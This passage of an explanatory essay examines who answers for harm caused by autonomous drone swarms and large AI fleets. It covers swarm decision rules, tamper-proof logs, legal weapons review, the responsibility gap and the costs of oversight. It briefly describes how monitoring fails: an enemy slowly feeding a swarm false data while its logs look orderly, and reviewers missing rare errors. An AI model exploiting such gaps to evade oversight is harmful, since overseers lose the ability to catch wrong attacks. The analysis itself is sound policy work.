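An engineer could therefore raise the risk to a civilian driver from one in 100,000 to one in ten without changing the individual drones. The first rule is tempting to relax because it lets 41% of military lorries escape. Whoever chooses the rule makes a moral decision, probably months before the attack and away from the people responsible for targeting. The figures also understate the civilian's risk under the first two rules, because copies of the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If all five drones always erred together, the risk would be 10% under every rule.

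Oktenli considers responsibility easiest to trace under the first pattern, because people's confirmations are explicit and recorded. But if software checks each drone's conditions instead of a person, five drones that agree produce five log entries and no human decision. In the second pattern, no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful. In the third, investigators know where to look, but they must find out whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do. An enemy who deceives the leader misdirects the whole group.

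Good records help in all three cases. Oktenli wants logs that nobody can alter afterwards, showing when sensors disagreed, what probability the system assigned to each identification and whether its assessment changed. But if an enemy slowly feeds false data to a swarm over several weeks, the logs will look orderly even though the swarm's attack is wrong.

He proposes that lawyers examine the decision rule in the legal review that states must already carry out for new weapons. Before a swarm flies, the reviewer should be able to say where a person exercises judgement in each mode of operation. This is one of the more practical suggestions for large numbers, since extra copies of a design need no extra review. However, the reviewer would have to examine the software that assigns targets as well as the drone. According to Small Wars Journal, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote CSIS's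 *Defining Autonomy*, argue that software that assigns targets across hundreds of platforms is in effect already selecting those targets.

Swarms may also expand commanders' legal duties. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence*, about uncrewed jets, argues that better sensors strengthen the duty to verify a target, because harm that was once unforeseeable becomes foreseeable. This would narrow the responsibility gap. But 500 drones can record far more footage than a commander could watch, so a court might hold the commander responsible for missing a warning sign that nobody had time to see.

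### Should states prohibit or restrict such weapons?

Campaigners for a ban hold that killing in war must be the act of someone who can account for it. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* traces this idea to the code that the jurist Francis Lieber wrote for Abraham Lincoln's government in 1863, which forbade soldiers to kill an enemy who had laid down his arms. Sparrow's imaginary aircraft breaks this rule. He also compares autonomous weapons to anti-personnel mines, which kill people nobody has chosen. On this view, a person who releases 10,000 drones to search for people has not decided to kill anyone in particular, and careful design beforehand does not change that.

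Sparrow's later article, *Robots and respect* (2016), bases his objection to autonomous weapons on respect for enemy soldiers. If he is right, making the weapons more accurate would not make them acceptable. A response in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones in this way. That seems plausible, since artillery is accepted even though it is hard to see how a shell conveys respect to the people it hits.

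Wood (2026) raises a more practical objection to Human Rights Watch's demand that people control individual attacks and not just overall operations. Wood calls some versions of this demand a ban in disguise, because they would also rule out anti-missile systems that hardly anyone opposes. The Red Cross proposes a narrower ban, which avoids most of this problem. The case for prohibition is strongest for weapons that target people, since someone can surrender at any moment and a mistake is irreversible, and much weaker for naval guns that shoot down missiles.

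### Can control rest on design and command?

Wood accepts that control is necessary but thinks people can exercise it entirely beforehand. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that control depends on people being in the policy loop.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can send it out at night, away from building sites. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the commander knowingly took that risk and should answer for it. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what a person has decided. He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, such as programs that recommend targets to people who then approve them without much thought. By his reasoning,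 an analyst who approves hundreds of targets may have less control than a commander who launches one unsupervised weapon after careful planning. Evidence that reviewers often accept wrong suggestions supports this view.

Wood's approach has demanding conditions. The people who deploy the weapons must act in good faith, know the weapons' limits, keep each deployment within a narrow area and time, and not use systems that learn in the field. Meeting these conditions for many weapons takes a lot of work. If an army launched 1,000 weapons a day at different places and spent 15 minutes considering who might be near each one, the planning would take 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. An army might well find 31 planners, but it would need more as it attacked more places.

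Wood's account also risks making control too easy to achieve. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his gun but uses it negligently. If so, the first premise of the argument is easy to satisfy, and the question becomes whether people took enough care. Wood seems to accept this, saying that he is not arguing in favour of autonomous weapons and that other moral and legal principles may forbid many uses of them.

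### Is it enough to save lives?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin rejects the first premise. As Simpson and Müller summarise his view, deploying such weapons is justified as long as fewer people die than if humans did the fighting. The obvious objection is that a lower total can hide an injustice to some of the people in it. Simpson and Müller take this seriously and try to answer it with an example partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman. A population of 20 million faces some risk of death, and a government can choose between policies:

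| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Cut everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Cut most people's risk but raise it for some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Cut everyone's risk, but unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

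Raising the risk for a million people is objectionable even though it saves more lives than the equal cut, because those people become five times as likely to die for the benefit of others. Nobody has this complaint about the last policy. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble it by sparing one side's soldiers the risk of combat while also making the other side's civilians safer than before. Giving everyone a risk of 1 in 2 million would be fairer and would also mean ten expected deaths, but the technology does not make that possible.

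They therefore set two conditions. If *r*₁ is a civilian's risk of unjust death from an all-human force and *r*₂ is the risk from a force that includes the machines, *r*₂ must be lower than *r*₁ and as low as is technically feasible.

They call the required reliability the tolerance level and compare it to the licensing of mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug is acceptable. If the limit is one hallucinating patient in 1,000, regulators have to look at results from many patients, and they license the drug rather than each pill. By the same reasoning, nobody has to review every decision a machine makes as long as someone knows the error rate.

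The scheme also partly addresses the problem of many hands. Regulators are to blame if they fail to set a proper standard, engineers if they build below it, and commanders if they use the weapon outside the conditions it was approved for. If everyone does their job and the machine still kills a civilian, Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame. They add that, in the case of the drug, its maker may still owe compensation. Sparrow would hardly be satisfied, because the relatives would learn only that the death was one of those the standard allowed for.

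Deploying machines in large numbers can also put civilians in more danger even if each attack is safer. Suppose human crews kill a civilian in one attack out of 50 and machines do so in one out of 100. If the machines are so cheap that the army makes 5,000 attacks instead of 1,000, civilian deaths rise from 20 to 50. Simpson and Müller's first condition correctly rules this out because it concerns the risk from the whole force, so a manufacturer can't show that its weapon meets the condition by citing only a lower error rate per attack.

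The approach also depends on facts that are hard to get in war. Arkin expects the machines to reduce the risk to civilians, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey expects them to increase it, and armies publish little that would settle the question. Robotaxis can at least be compared with human drivers, and so far the comparison favours Waymo. Pedestrians who never ride in the cars also benefit if the cars hit fewer people. The approach works less well for privacy, because people may never find out that a drone filmed them at home, and the error is then not counted.

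### Do rivals make restraint too costly?

Some people who would prefer more human control think military competition rules it out. A writer in War on the Rocks argues that the first force to achieve true swarming, without a central controller, could overwhelm opponents who have not prepared for it. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that once one country can deploy weapons that need no oversight, every country will have a powerful incentive to do the same. If requiring human approval means losing a war, the civilians whom the army was defending will be among those harmed.

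This is a serious argument for having defences against swarms, but not for skipping human approval of planned attacks. Armies also have their own reasons to want control. Semafor reports that a senior American special operations officer warned that troops must be careful that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

Simpson and Müller pointed to the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, in which many countries gave up anti-personnel landmines even though others might keep them. They also thought states would find it easier to give up autonomous weapons before acquiring them. Both points are weaker now. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, several of Russia's neighbours have decided to leave it, and Ukraine is reportedly using AI-guided Hornets by the thousand.

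Companies can make a similar argument about their competitors, but it is less persuasive because a government can impose the same staffing rule on every robotaxi company in its territory, and nobody can do that with two armies at war.

### What the practical options cost

Most organisations can limit a deployment in several ways rather than choosing between a million machines and none. Each way shifts some risk onto different people.

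| Option | Main cost | Who bears the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the number of machines per overseer | Wages, or a smaller fleet | People whom the missing machines would have helped |
| Narrow the contexts | Lost uses | People outside the permitted settings |
| Slow the updates | Known faults last longer | People who encounter those faults |
| Fund more oversight | Wages and scarce experts | People harmed by errors that reviewers miss |
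| Accept a stated error rate | Harm up to that rate, and compensation | People exposed to the machines, often without their agreement |

A cap of ten machines per person would require 10,000 overseers on duty for the hypothetical fleet of 100,000, or about 40,000 employees to cover every hour of the week. Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent would require about 9,300 employees. The looser cap is much cheaper, but if the machines need frequent help, the overseers become moral crumple zones, people blamed for failures they had little control over.

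Using the systems in fewer contexts reduces the work needed before deployment. In the larger version of the invented programme, going from 20 contexts to five would cut the number of refinement teams from 3,200 to 800. But a robotaxi company that serves only the easiest districts leaves everyone else with human drivers, and an army that keeps its robots out of towns has to send soldiers there. These drawbacks may be acceptable, but the people who bear them seldom take part in the decision.

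Slower updates give people time to examine each version, but a fault can do more harm in the meantime. If a fault causes 100 errors a day and is corrected in the next release, it can cause up to 700 errors when releases are weekly and up to 9,100 when they are 13 weeks apart. An organisation that slows its updates therefore needs an exception for urgent corrections, and someone has to make sure programmers use it only for those.

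More oversight may cost less than it sounds. Spending a minute on each of the invented fleet's decisions would take about 2,900 full-time employees. At $60,000 each, that is around $175 million a year, or 48 cents per decision. That is trivial for a decision to fire on a vehicle, where the main obstacles are broken radio links, a lack of time and a shortage of qualified people. For a software agent that sorts emails, it could be more than the work is worth. Extra reviewers also help only if they notice errors, which they often fail to do when errors are rare.

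Stating an error rate at least makes the remaining harm explicit. At one error in 10,000 decisions, the hypothetical fleet would make 36,500 errors a year. That might be tolerable if most of the errors could be undone, as with a misfiled document, and intolerable if they were deaths. Simpson and Müller say public authorities should set the rate, because the people at risk cannot judge it and often have not consented. An organisation that set its own rate would be deciding how much harm to other people to accept in return for its savings.

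People who are harmed would also need a way to have their own cases reviewed. If one decision in 1,000 led to a complaint and each complaint took half an hour to investigate, the fleet would need about 63 investigators a day. This would work only if the machines kept records and the people affected knew that a machine had made a decision about them.
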